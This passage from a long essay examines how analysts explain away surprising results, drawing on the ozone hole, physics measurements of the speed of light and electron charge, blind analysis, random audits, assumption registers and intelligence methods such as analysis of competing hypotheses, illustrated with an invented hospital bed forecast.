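The ozone hole was real, so no repair to the satellite would have removed it from the data. The models were wrong because they left out chemical reactions on polar clouds, and fieldwork in 1987 gave definitive evidence that chlorine was responsible. NASA's software also had to change. The team extended its standard ozone profiles below 200 Dobson units by extrapolating from the two lowest, which gave somewhat inaccurate values but the right pattern.

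#### The popular story and the conflicting accounts

Many people have heard that NASA's computers threw the low readings away, and that its scientists found them only after the British paper appeared. The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim tried to trace this story. In *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990), he published a reply from McPeters, then head of NASA's ozone processing team. McPeters wrote that the software marked doubtful readings but never discarded them, and he traced the myth to a colleague's mistaken answer in a television interview. The abstract supports him, because NASA submitted it in December 1984, about five months before the British paper came out.

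The accounts disagree about some details. McPeters, in a letter, and Schmidt say the software flagged readings below 180 Dobson units, whereas Bhartia and McPeters mention only readings far outside the range of 200 to 650. Both could be right if the profiles ended at 200 and the flag was set a little lower. Processing of the October data began in June, July or August 1984, depending on the account. Schmidt writes that nobody had observed a value below 200 before 1983, but Bhartia and McPeters say values of about 200 had appeared in satellite records since 1970, so the low numbers alone did not surprise them.

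Farman gave a less kind account in an oral history that a reader quotes below Schmidt's article. He said that NASA was flagging something like 70% of its October data and nobody was looking. He was also speaking many years later, and both sides had reason to care about who was first. The dated abstract is better evidence than anyone's memory. It shows that NASA's scientists had looked, but not how promptly.

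Researchers missed other chances to compare results. In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to NASA asking whether satellites could confirm readings of about 200 at Halley Bay, but his letter reached a group that worked with balloons. In 1984 the Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi presented low readings from another Antarctic station at a conference. According to another reader of Schmidt's article, people there told him to check his calibration.

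Each group was thus doubting its own equipment, or hearing others doubt it, while different instruments elsewhere were giving similar results. Suppose each of three instruments had a one-in-five chance of a fault that made its readings too low. There would be only a 1 in 125 chance that all three had such faults by coincidence. This is why someone with a surprising output should ask early whether anyone else has had a similar one.

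Anyone reviewing this case now knows that the hole was real, which makes the delay look worse than it was. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues discuss in *Behind Human Error* how knowing the outcome affects whom people blame. NASA's team took about six months to get from flagged readings to a conference abstract, and spent part of that time waiting for a second set of measurements. This was a sound way to handle the surprise, given the contrary readings from the South Pole.

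### Why people keep explaining surprises away

Fixation means staying with a first diagnosis while the evidence against it builds up. People have many ways to do this. Chinn and Brewer (1993), in *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition*, identified seven responses to data that contradict a theory, drawing on the history of science and on studies of students. In the invented hospital, a manager who believes that admissions multiplied by average stay gives the number of occupied beds could respond to the forecast of 130 in any of these ways:

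1. Ignore it, and plan for 90 without giving a reason.
2. Reject it: "The data must be bad."
3. Exclude it: "The formula was never meant for the flu season."
4. Put it aside: "We'll understand this one day."
5. Reinterpret it: "There will be 130 patients, but only because of a backlog."
6. Change something minor, such as adding a winter correction to the formula.
7. Change the theory, by giving up the assumption that arrivals are steady.

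Only the last response changes a central belief. A fault explanation is a form of the second, though the manager may move on to the others once her checks find no fault. Chinn and Brewer (1998), in *An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science*, found general support for the list but added an eighth response. Any of these responses can be correct in a particular case, but fixation means choosing among them by how well they protect the theory.

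People often reject data without being able to say what is wrong with them. In a study that Chinn and Brewer describe, chemistry students obtained correct results that contradicted what they believed, and 45% said the results were wrong. Nearly half of those students, or about one in five of the whole group, gave only a vague reason or just asserted that there was an error.

Knowing that errors are common can make this worse. In another experiment, participants trying to discover a rule heard that evidence against their hypothesis had a 20% chance of being wrong. They often rejected such evidence, apparently assuming that it belonged to the wrong 20%, even though four out of five contradictory results would be sound. The overall error rate is a reason to check a result, but if the checks find no fault, it is a poor reason to reject the result.

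Knowing a subject well doesn't necessarily protect people from wrongly blaming a fault, because it also helps them think of excuses. Chinn and Brewer recount a study of people with firm views on whether the death penalty deters crime. These people became less sure of their view after reading research against it, but when they then read criticisms of the research methods, they became surer than they had been at the start. An experienced analyst can supply such criticisms herself, since she can probably think of a dozen ways for an admissions file to go wrong.

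People may also keep blaming faults because they have no other explanation. Students in one classroom believed that a light bulb uses up some of the electric current. When meters showed the same current on both sides of the bulb, some blamed the apparatus, then the bulb, then the battery. They resisted the result because they couldn't see why a battery would run down if all the current came back, and they changed their minds only after the teacher found an analogy that explained this. Similarly, a manager may keep blaming the data because she can't think of another way to forecast beds. She can admit that the search for a fault has failed without having another method. Writing "Cause unknown after three clean checks" is accurate and lets her colleagues know where help is needed.

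Hoffman and Woods (2005), in *Toward a Theory of Complex and Cognitive Systems*, describe a more general cause, the "reductive tendency", which they had discussed with the psychologist Paul Feltovich. The idea is that anyone learning about a subject will, at any given time, have incomplete and somewhat simplified knowledge of it. They add that this applies to designers of new technology too. A designer and a user may therefore share the same simplification. If both think of arrivals as steady, the designer will build that assumption into the software, and the user will see nothing missing when she checks it.

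### Signs that a fault explanation is failing

One warning sign is that somebody has named a fault but nobody has demonstrated it. To demonstrate a fault, staff should be able to point to it and show that the surprising output disappears when they repair it and returns when they put it back. The neutrino physicists did something close to this when they compared the signals with the cable properly and badly connected, and saw the delay of 73 billionths of a second. A clerk who blames duplicates for the forecast of 130 is still guessing if she can't list the patients concerned.

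Blaming a person can have the same weakness. In 1796 the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne dismissed his assistant because the assistant's observations differed from his own. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, note that the astronomer Bessel later studied the case and identified systematic causes of imprecise observations. Replacing the assistant would not have removed those causes.

Staff should also be suspicious of a repair that removes the surprise and changes nothing else, because a real fault usually leaves other traces. The bad cable put OPERA's clock out of step with LVD's for more than three years, and the error also affected the timing of particles that had nothing to do with the neutrino beam. Suppose the hospital's clerk says that the software has double-counted eight patients a day since the start of the month, which would explain all 40 extra beds. The file should then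 contain 80 more admissions over ten days than the front desk's own register. If both show 260, the explanation is wrong, even if her correction brings the forecast down to exactly 90.

A filter can hide a surprising result if its designer relied on the assumption now in dispute. Suppose a hospital usually admits 18 people a day, and a programmer has set the software to discard any day with more than 25 as a typing error. In one week the true numbers are 18, 17, 19, 27, 29, 28 and 30. The software drops the last four days, averages the other three and gets 18. With an average stay of five days, it forecasts 90 beds, which looks normal. The average over all seven days is 24, which gives a forecast of 120 beds.

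Nobody would question a forecast of 90, so the number of discarded days is the only clue. In the same way, a sudden rise in flags, concentrated over Antarctica, alerted NASA's team. The staff should therefore have the software report how many readings it discards and where they come from, and run the forecast with and without the filter. If the forecast depends heavily on the filter, they need evidence for the cut-off that doesn't rely on the assumption behind it. Past experience can't supply all of that evidence. NASA's limit was reasonable when the team set it, because Antarctic ozone had not yet fallen that far.

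Finally, the staff may find a new excuse for each anomaly. Suppose the hospital has had four surprisingly high forecasts in two months. The managers blamed the first on duplicates, the second on late discharge records, the third on a bank holiday and the fourth on a new clerk. Each explanation might have a 60% chance of being right, but if they are independent, the chance that all four are right is

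0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.13, or 13%.

A single wrong assumption could account for all four forecasts. That comparison isn't conclusive, because one badly run records office could also produce several different faults, and the neutrino experiment did have two. But the managers can see the pattern only if somebody keeps the four explanations in one place. When each forecast has its own file and a different person on duty, nobody notices that the earlier forecasts were also blamed on faults.

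A manager can guard against all of this by writing down what the fault explanation predicts before the repair. She might write, "If duplicates are the cause, we will find about eight a day, the front desk's register will show 18 admissions a day, and the corrected forecast will be between 80 and 100." If the clerk finds one duplicate a day and the register shows 25 admissions, most of the surprise is still unexplained. The manager should then record that result against her explanation, and look for another fault to explain the rest only if she has already reached her stopping point and begun the review.

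## Checking expected results as hard as surprising ones

All the checks so far began with a surprising result. Nobody would have checked an ordinary-looking forecast, such as 92 beds, so any error in it would have remained.

### What survives when people check only surprises

In another invented example, a team runs an analysis 1,000 times, and 200 of the runs contain an error. Half of the errors give a surprising result and half give an expected one. Another 40 results are surprising but correct. The team checks every surprising result and finds every error among them.

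| Result | Correct runs | Runs with an error | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising, so the team checks it | 40 | 100 | 71% |
| Expected, so the team doesn't | 760 | 100 | 12% |

The team repairs 100 errors and keeps 100. Every error that remains agrees with what the team expected.

The team's records will now make it overconfident. They list 100 errors in surprising results and none in expected ones, which seems to confirm that expected results are correct. If 95 of the repaired runs now give expected results, the team can also say that 955 of its 1,000 results fit its assumptions. But 100 of those fit because of an error, and some of these errors may be hiding results that would count against the assumptions.

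Fixing a real fault can make a result worse. Suppose the hospital will need 110 beds. Duplicate records add 20 to the forecast, and missing records of patients transferred from elsewhere take 20 off, so the errors cancel and the forecast is 110. The manager expects 90, so she looks for a fault, finds the duplicates and removes them. The forecast falls to 90, and she stops looking because it matches her expectation. It is now 20 beds too low, and she trusts it more than she did before.

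Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, call this stopping bias, and think it is probably the most common kind of bias in their field. Jeng, in *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*, gives a likely example. Nichols and Hull measured the pressure of light and reported that it agreed with Maxwell's theory to within 1%. Other physicists later found several mistakes in Nichols and Hull's arithmetic, including logarithms to the wrong base, and the corrected figure was 10% off. Jeng suspects that the pair would have checked more carefully if the mistakes had pushed the result away from the theory. *How scientists fool themselves*, a 2015 feature in *Nature*, describes a coding error that the statistician Andrew Gelman missed because the results "seemed perfectly reasonable".

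### Retesting bad news

In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez published experiments on how much evidence people want before they accept a conclusion. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes one in which the pair told people they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put saliva on a test strip and waited, but the strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Some people believed an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others believed it meant they had the deficiency. Those who thought they had the deficiency took longer to accept that the test had finished, were more likely to test themselves again, and rated the test as less accurate.

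In another of the experiments, people turned over cards with unflattering information about a student's intelligence. Decision Science News reports that they turned over only a few if they disliked him, but kept going if they liked him, looking for something nice to say.

An unwelcome result is not quite the same as a surprising one. Someone who feels well has some reason to doubt that she has a serious deficiency, so some of the retesting may have been sensible. Disliking a student is no evidence about his intelligence, so what participants did with the cards is harder to excuse. Edwards and Smith (1996), who studied belief rather than preference, wrote that psychologists by then widely accepted that people examine an argument more closely when it conflicts with what they already think.

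If people check surprising results harder than expected ones, the errors that remain should tend to favour what they expected, and there is some evidence that they do. Jeng describes a review of 21 psychology studies, covering about 140,000 observations by more than 300 people, in which observers' written records could be compared with a machine's. If the mistakes had been merely careless, half should have favoured the observer's hypothesis, but about two-thirds did. The observers may have misheard or misread in the direction they expected, or corrected only the slips that looked odd.

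### The speed of light

Physicists have measured some quantities many times over a century, so we can check whether their results tracked the true value or earlier results. *Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac, 2022) traces measurements of the speed of light, for which the accepted value today is about 299,792.5 kilometres per second.

| Year | Measured by | Result (km/s) | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
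| 1935 | Michelson, Pease and Pearson | 299,774 | ±6 |
| 1937 | Anderson | 299,771 | ±15 |
| 1940 | Hüttel | 299,771 | ±10 |
| 1941 | Anderson | 299,776 | ±14 |
| 1947 | Essen | 299,793 | ±9 |
| 1949 | Bergstrand | 299,796 | ±2 |
| 1949 | Aslakson | 299,792.4 | ±2.4 |
| 1950 | Bergstrand | 299,792.7 | ±0.25 |

The first four results agree closely, and all are too low. The physicist Raymond Birge used them and others to recommend 299,776, give or take 4. He later noted that eight results from this period, by six investigators using four methods, agreed with one another about twice as well as their stated uncertainties implied. He explained that a new apparatus at first gives results far from the accepted value, so the investigator hunts for errors until his result is close to that value, and then stops.

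Radar engineers helped expose the mistake because they had to find real places on the ground. They calculated distances by timing radio signals and multiplying by the speed of light, so Birge's figure made their results about 5.5 metres too short in every 100 kilometres. Carl Aslakson, who was surveying by radar, noticed that his distances disagreed with those measured on the ground. He rechecked his devices and calculations for faults and, as a last resort, calculated what speed of light would make the distances match. Mary Jane Camplair of the Army Map Service had independently analysed the same discrepancy and arrived at almost the same speed. She also confirmed that the discrepancy varied with distance, as it should if the speed was wrong.

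Deference to the accepted value may not be the whole explanation. Birge set the uncertainty of the 1935 result at ±6 after separating its readings into "good" and "bad" ones. All the readings together give ±13.3, which makes the modern value not especially surprising. But the larger uncertainty also makes the close agreement between the early results harder to explain, because less certain measurements should be more scattered.

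### How common this is in physics

Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors. According to their figures, as given on the blog Overcoming Bias, the true value fell outside the 98% interval for 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties, compared with the expected 2%. In seven smaller sets, the share ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

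Jeng points out that underestimating errors doesn't show that anyone worked towards an expected answer. The evidence for that comes from results that agree too well. Henrion and Fischhoff found such results in comparisons of two standards of electrical resistance, whose ratio should be exactly 1 if everyone has calibrated correctly. Given the stated uncertainties, the results had only a 1 in 200 chance of falling so close to 1. More recently, astronomers may also have worked towards an expected answer. *A Problem with the Clustering of Recent Measures of the Distance* (2007) examines 31 studies of the distance to the Large Magellanic Cloud, a nearby galaxy. Estimates were widely scattered until about 2002, when they began to cluster too tightly around a prominent published value.

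Klein and Roodman compared measurements of four particle properties with the published average at the time of each measurement and with the 2004 average. They used a statistic that should be about 1 per measurement if the results scatter around a value as much as their uncertainties imply. It was 1.6 for the earlier averages and 3.0 for the 2004 averages, so the results were closer to what physicists already believed than to the better, later values. Klein and Roodman call the effect "not striking" and say it can't prove bias, because experiments that share a technique can share its errors. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) makes the same point. The Particle Data Group, which compiles these measurements, says in a passage quoted by *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016) that most of its histories show only "a dull progression" towards greater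 precision.

Laboratories that don't know what answer to expect provide a more telling comparison. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, analysed 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. Some came from exercises in which several laboratories measured the same sample without knowing its expected value or each other's results. Pairs of these results differed by more than five times their combined uncertainty 12% of the time, compared with 2.4% in particle physics and 2% in medical research. If the stated uncertainties were right and errors followed a bell curve, a gap that large would occur less than once in a million pairs. Knowing the expected answer may therefore make results agree better than they should. But the exercises covered different quantities, from contaminated food to standard weights, and some laboratories may have been worse at judging their uncertainties.

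### Feynman's story about Millikan

The physicist Richard Feynman gave a well-known example of unequal scrutiny. Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron using falling oil drops, but his result was slightly low because he used the wrong value for the viscosity of air. According to Feynman, later physicists looked harder for mistakes when their result was well above Millikan's than when it was close to his, so the published values rose only gradually to the correct one.

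Feynman gave no source for his story. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) collected the published values its author could find, and they only partly fit the story. In units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, Millikan reported 1.592 in 1913, and the modern value is 1.602. X-ray measurements gave 1.592 in 1928, 1.599 in 1929 and 1.603 in 1931, the last slightly above the modern value. In 1936 one oil-drop experiment gave 1.607 and another gave 1.585, lower than Millikan's result. Researchers changed methods quickly and the results then scattered somewhat, with little sign of a slow climb. SciPython finds only two new measurements by other methods that look tied to Millikan's value, and the uncertainty range of one includes the modern value.

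This collection comes from a physics website and may be incomplete. We also can't tell from published values how hard anyone looked for mistakes before publishing, so Feynman may have described the habit correctly even if he was wrong about the numbers.

Historians have argued more about Millikan's own choices. He wrote that his paper included every drop he had studied over 60 days, but his notebooks show that he left some out. Jeng accepts that the equipment had plainly failed for some of these, but thinks Millikan excluded a few only because their charge was too far from the value he believed was correct, which appears to be fraud. Ashworth writes in *Robert Millikan* that later historical studies have largely vindicated Millikan, because he had good reason to consider those measurements uncertain. Both explanations could be right, for different drops. But Millikan often knew a drop's charge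 before he decided whether to keep it, so even he could not be sure that the charge had played no part in the decision.

### Hiding the answer until the checks are done

Blind analysis prevents an analyst from stopping when the result looks right, because she finishes debugging the data and code before she can see the real result. In an essay in *Nature*, the social psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter called for wider use of the method (Stanford News, 2015). Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* explains that it takes at least two people, one to disguise the data and another to analyse them.

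Klein and Roodman describe a method that physicists used in an experiment called KTeV. The computer displayed

displayed result = (+1 or −1) × true result + secret number,

and chose both the sign and the secret number at random. Suppose a colleague does this to the invented hospital's forecast of 130, with a minus sign and a secret number of 200. The analyst sees 70. She removes duplicates worth five beds, the true forecast falls to 125, and her screen changes to 75. She can see that the duplicates mattered, but not whether removing them brought the forecast closer to the 90 that everyone expects. When her checks are complete, she writes down that she has finished, and her colleague reveals the result.

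The disguise fails if she can work out the answer another way. In this hospital, anyone who sees 26 admissions and an average stay of five days can multiply them. Physicists measuring the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, faced a similar problem and split the work between two groups. Each group measured one of the two quantities they needed and kept its figure disguised from the other until both had finished. The hospital could have one person check the admissions and another check the lengths of stay.

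Blinding can change a result substantially. Jeng describes how William Fairbank's group measured the electric charge on small metal spheres and got −0.343, 0.001 and +0.328 times the charge of an electron. These were very close to the multiples of one third expected from free quarks, which the group was looking for. Other laboratories found no free quarks, so the group added an unknown number to its data and repeated the calculations. It then got 0.189 and 0.253, which fitted no major theory.

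The main drawbacks of blinding are delay and missed discoveries. Klein and Roodman quote a physicist who was searching for a rare particle decay and concentrated on removing background noise, because the limit from an earlier experiment suggested that the signal would be tiny. The signal was about 100 times larger than that limit, and he could have seen it on the first day. Klein and Roodman suggest leaving part of the data open for exploration. They also say that a blind analyst who finds an obvious mistake after the results are revealed should correct it and report when she made the correction. Blinding doesn't fix a bad instrument or a wrong assumption, and it probably can't work where someone must inspect each case to decide whether it counts.

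It is also unsuitable for live operations, since a nurse can't respond to a sepsis score she isn't allowed to see. A hospital can still use it when testing new software, recalibrating a model or reviewing old forecasts.

### Audits, planted errors and a fixed checklist

For systems in daily use, the simplest remedy is to check a random sample of unsurprising outputs. In the invented count of 1,000 runs, 100 of the team's 860 expected results are wrong. If the team audits 50 of the 860, it should find about six errors, and the chance of finding none is below 1%. At two hours per result, the audit takes 100 hours, compared with 1,720 for checking them all. Even if all 50 are correct, the true error rate could still be nearly 6%.

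The cases to audit have to be chosen at random, because people asked to pick a few typical ones will probably pick those they already trust. An audit might have exposed the QRISK2 fault years earlier if a practice had randomly picked ten patients a month, typed in their details by hand, and compared the resulting scores with the automatic ones. Audits usually come too late to change the decision being checked, so they are mainly useful against errors that recur.

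A team can measure the imbalance directly by planting errors. Suppose a colleague puts 20 errors into copies of old files, ten that make the forecast surprising and ten that leave it within the manager's usual range. If the staff find nine of the first ten and three of the second, they are checking ordinary forecasts much less thoroughly. The 30% catch rate on ordinary forecasts also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors they have missed. If they found six real errors in ordinary-looking files, there were probably about 20, so about 14 remain. This assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones.

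Klein and Roodman describe physicists who add false events to their data to hide the true count. They make the false events as realistic as possible and tag them for later removal. A hospital that plants errors to test how well staff check results needs the same precautions. It should never plant them in the live system, where someone might staff a ward based on one.

With a fixed checklist, staff check every run the same way, whatever the result. At ten minutes a day, the checks would take about 61 hours a year, though software can do much of the work. The list won't reveal faults nobody thought to include, and staff may start ticking boxes without looking. In an emergency, there may be time for only the few most important items.

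Surprising results will still need extra checks, and staff should repeat each check on a recent ordinary run. This can catch errors in the ordinary run, and it also tests whether a suspected fault explains the surprising result. If the clerk finds eight duplicates a day in the file behind the forecast of 130, they seem to explain all 40 extra beds. But if last month's file also has eight a day and gave a forecast of 90, the duplicates can't explain the rise.

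### When unequal checking is reasonable

Checking surprising results harder is often sensible, because they are more often wrong. In the invented count, 71% of surprising results contain an error, compared with 12% of expected ones, so each hour of checking finds about six times as many errors among the surprising results. If the team ranks checks by the probability of finding an error divided by the time the check takes, it should check those first.

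That argument settles which results to check first, but not whether to check expected results at all. Suppose an error typically makes the hospital open five unneeded beds at its usual cost of £1,000 each, wasting £5,000. If 12% of ordinary-looking forecasts contain such an error and checks catch it, each forecast checked saves about £600 on average. If a check costs £60 of someone's time, it is worth doing as long as the error rate is above about 1.2%. The team also can't know the error rate for expected results without auditing some of them.

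The argument is weakest when the expectation comes from results that people checked unequally. Each physicist who stopped checking at about 299,775 gave the next physicist more reason to distrust a higher figure. A laboratory that measured 299,792 in 1941 would have been correct, but because four published results disagreed with it, it would have seemed to have good reason to keep looking for a mistake.

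## Writing out the assumptions and having them challenged

The staff of the invented hospital could check surprising and unsurprising forecasts equally carefully and still never examine an assumption. They can open the admissions file and read the code, but perhaps nobody has written down the assumptions.

The forecast needs only one line of code, which multiplies admissions by the average stay. That line depends on several assumptions about patients, but none of them appears in it. Anything the programmer never thought of is even harder to find, because there is no line for a reviewer to question.

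Error messages won't reveal the problem either. Software can report a missing file or a word in a column of numbers, but 26 × 5 is a valid calculation whatever the patients do. Peng warns that people may conclude an analysis is correct because the program ran without error and produced a sensible output. Asking a colleague may not help if she learned the same method and makes the same simplifications.

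### An assumption register

An assumption register is a list with a row for each assumption. Here are three rows for the invented hospital, where admissions have risen from the usual 18 a day to 26:

| Assumption | Reason for believing it | What staff would see if it were false | What depends on it | Owner | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every admission has the same average stay, five days | Last year's patients stayed five days on average | One group of patients goes home much sooner than the rest | If the eight extra patients a day stay only one day, the forecast should be 98, not 130 | Discharge coordinator | 1 December, or when a new unit opens |
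| Arrivals are steady | Daily admissions varied little last summer | This week's admissions differ from last week's by more than 10% | Just after a sudden jump, the forecast can be 24 beds too high | Emergency department manager | Every Monday in winter |
| Admissions don't depend on how full the hospital is | Nobody postponed operations for lack of beds last year | Staff postpone operations on full days | If they postpone four a day, the forecast should be 110, not 130 | Operations manager | 1 December |

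The 98 in the first row comes from counting the two groups of patients separately:

(18 × 5) + (8 × 1) = 98 occupied beds.

That is inside the manager's written range of 80 to 100. Multiplying admissions by the average stay would still work if the software used this month's average, which would be 98 ÷ 26, or about 3.77 days. The mistake would be to assume that a new kind of patient stays as long as last year's patients did.

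Each entry in the first column has to be a claim that could turn out to be false. "The data are representative" is too vague, because nobody could say what the wards would look like if it were wrong. The second column shows how much support the assumption has. PHIA, the office that sets standards for British intelligence assessment, asks analysts to distinguish judgements that rely on information from those that rely only on assumptions. An honest entry such as "we have always done it this way" is useful because readers can see from it that there is no evidence.

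Staff can use the third column to see what to look for and the fourth to decide which rows to spend time on. *The Aqua Book*, the UK government's guidance on analytical models, calls for a single senior owner for each model. Individual assumptions need owners too, because the person responsible for the forecast may never talk to anyone who discharges patients. Each row also needs a review date, since an assumption that was true last summer can become false by winter.

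To find assumptions for the list, an analyst can ask how her conclusion could be false, an approach Peng describes for statements about data. Each answer leads to a premise, which may depend on other premises, and she works back until she reaches something outside the analysis that people trust or have verified. For example, the forecast of 130 would be wrong if the average stay had fallen, which might have happened if the new patients had less serious problems. A count of recent discharges by type of patient could show whether they did.

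Registers can easily grow too long for anyone to read. The manager's range runs from 80 to 100, so an assumption that could shift the forecast by only two or three beds can usually be left out. A register also contains only what its author noticed, so other people have to add to it.

### Why varying the parameters isn't enough

To test a forecast, modellers often run a sensitivity analysis, changing the model's parameters to see how much the output moves. Suppose the hospital's analyst varies both figures by 10%. The lowest forecast is 23.4 × 4.5, or about 105 beds, and the highest is 28.6 × 5.5, or about 157. If the eight extra patients a day stay only one day, the hospital needs 98 beds, which is below the range. A manager who sees "105 to 157" will think the hospital needs extra beds even in the best case.

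The analyst could reach 98 by trying a wider range of values, but she wouldn't learn why it was right. An average stay of 3.77 days works only while eight of every 26 patients go home after a day. If the number of short-stay patients doubled to 16 a day, the hospital would need 90 + 16 = 106 beds, but the adjusted formula would give 34 × 3.77, or about 128. She could adjust the average every month, but each new value would fail when the mix of patients changed again. Changing the formula's two parameters can't fix this because the formula has no term for the type of patient.

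For the same reason, a sensitivity analysis can lead an analyst to work on the wrong problem. In this formula, a 10% rise in either figure raises the forecast by 10%, so the analyst might recommend measuring both more precisely. But calculating last year's average stay to two decimal places would not help if this year's patients are different.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *A Comprehensive Strategy of Hydrogeologic Modeling and Uncertainty Analysis for Nuclear Facilities* (2003) addresses this problem in groundwater models. It treats both an incomplete conceptual framework and uncertain parameters as sources of uncertainty, and includes a sequence of questions for the officials who review such models.

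Andrea Saltelli and colleagues proposed a broader review called sensitivity auditing. An auditor still examines how the numbers affect the result, and also asks who built the model and why, which assumptions nobody mentioned, whether the modellers understated their uncertainty, and whether the model answers the right question. In the invented hospital, the software predicts how many beds patients will occupy, but the managers are deciding how many nurses to book. If many of the one-day patients leave before evening, even an accurate forecast could lead them to book too many nurses for the night.

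The argument for auditing a model's framing is strong, because no calculation inside the model can show that the model answers the wrong question. But the audit requires judgement, and two competent auditors may disagree about what the right question is.

### Checking key assumptions

Intelligence agencies have developed several methods for bringing assumptions into the open, partly in response to the mistaken assessment before the 2003 invasion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. One is the key assumptions check. An online summary of *A Tradecraft Primer*, a CIA handbook, gives four steps:

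1. Write down the current conclusion.
2. List every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for the conclusion to hold.
3. Challenge each premise.
4. Keep only those that must be true.

The hospital's staff would write, "We will need 130 beds on Monday," and list their premises, including the three in the register. When they challenged the first, somebody might ask whether the extra patients resemble the usual ones. If the list also included "Admissions will stay at 26 a day all winter," they would cross it out because Monday's forecast doesn't need it.

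*Key Assumptions Check*, a guide to the method, recommends the check most strongly at the start of a project. It also suggests one before finalising any judgement, and when a group has worked on a subject long enough to form a fixed view. The last case would include a team that has spent three days looking for a fault.

There is little evidence that an assumptions check works. For *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce interviewed managers, analysts and methods specialists in 2014 and found that no agency routinely measured how such techniques affected the quality of its work. They also examined a small sample of intelligence publications. The minority that used structured techniques covered a broader range of outcomes, but careful analysts may be more likely to do both. An assumptions check may also leave no trace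 in the finished paper, which makes its effect hard to study.

Many analysts told Artner and colleagues that structured techniques take too long, especially for work with short deadlines. Supporters reply that using them early saves editing time later. The techniques probably won't help people who treat them as a formality.

### Comparing explanations in a table

Analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH, is a more elaborate method that Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. Applied to the forecast, its main steps are:

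1. List all the possible explanations, such as duplicate records, more patients with ordinary stays, and more patients with short stays.
2. List the evidence.
3. Draw a table with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence. Rate every combination from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove evidence that fits all the explanations equally well. "Admissions in the file have risen" would go, because all three explanations predict it.
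5. Add up only the negative ratings for each explanation. The one with the smallest negative total ranks as the most likely.
6. Check how far the result depends on a few pieces of evidence, and write down what future observations would support or contradict it.

The fifth step of ACH is meant to stop people from collecting support for a favourite explanation, but it also throws away information. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example in which one hypothesis has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and another has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. ACH ranks the second higher because its negative total is smaller, although almost nothing supports it.

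Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, reported a randomised test with 50 British intelligence analysts. Half of them received half a day of ACH training and used the method, while the others could work as they liked. Each had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The researchers told them each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. The most likely tribe was the Conda, with a probability of 46%.

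| Result | ACH group | Other analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered how well each clue separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier ratings | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

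Random guessing would have produced about six correct answers in each group, so neither group did well. ACH made analysts more likely to examine their evidence and assumptions, as its instructions told them to, but no more accurate.

Ignoring the population shares could cause a large error in this task. Multiplying the 12 clues alone puts the Acanda tribe slightly ahead of the Conda, at 36% to 33%. But only 5% of the population is Acanda, and including that fact cuts the tribe's probability to 8%. Similarly, an ACH table for the hospital would leave out the fact that most of the hospital's earlier surprises came from duplicate records, unless somebody thought to add it.

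There are reasons not to reject ACH on this evidence alone. Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule of counting just the negative ratings, so the experiment tested the method as people use it. The researchers also asked the other group to consider every hypothesis and explain why they rejected the alternatives, which may have given that group some of ACH's benefit. Finally, everyone received a complete list of tribes, so the task could not measure whether ACH helps people think of explanations missing from their list, which may be the main help someone with a surprising forecast needs.

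Other tests have produced mixed results. Dhami and colleagues describe an experiment with 24 people in which ACH reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but only among those with no experience of analysis. In another study, of 27 junior engineers, those using ACH didn't consistently think of more hypotheses than those using one of two other techniques. Artner and colleagues cite a study from 2000 in which structured hypothesis testing clearly improved accuracy in one experiment and had little effect in another. A 2017 review called the evidence for ACH highly credible, but Mandel and colleagues reject that conclusion because the studies were small, often had poor control groups and rarely measured accuracy.

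A small study of twenty students gives some support to writing out premises. The students used either ordinary ACH or a version that also prompted them for their conclusions, the premises behind them, and critical questions about the argument. Dhami and colleagues report that the second group stated its assumptions more explicitly, but that it is unclear whether this would make judgements more accurate. An assumption register also makes assumptions visible, but someone still has to find out whether they are true.

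Combining several people's estimates had a clearer benefit. Mandel and colleagues took probability judgements from the same 50 analysts, adjusted each person's figures to obey the rules of probability, and averaged them across people. The average error fell by 61%. A hospital could do a simple version of this. A manager might give three explanations probabilities of 60%, 40% and 20%. These add up to 120%, so she divides each by 1.2 to get 50%, 33% and 17%. Two colleagues do the same without seeing her figures, and the three average their results. Averaging is reasonable here, unlike with the forecasts of 90 and 130, because the three people are estimating how likely each explanation is.

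Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, argue that connecting these techniques more closely with forecasting methods would improve analysts' judgements about the future. Anyone who attaches a probability to a forecast can later compare the forecast with what happened, so closer links would also help to fill the gap in evidence that Artner and colleagues found.

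### Imagining that the forecast has failed

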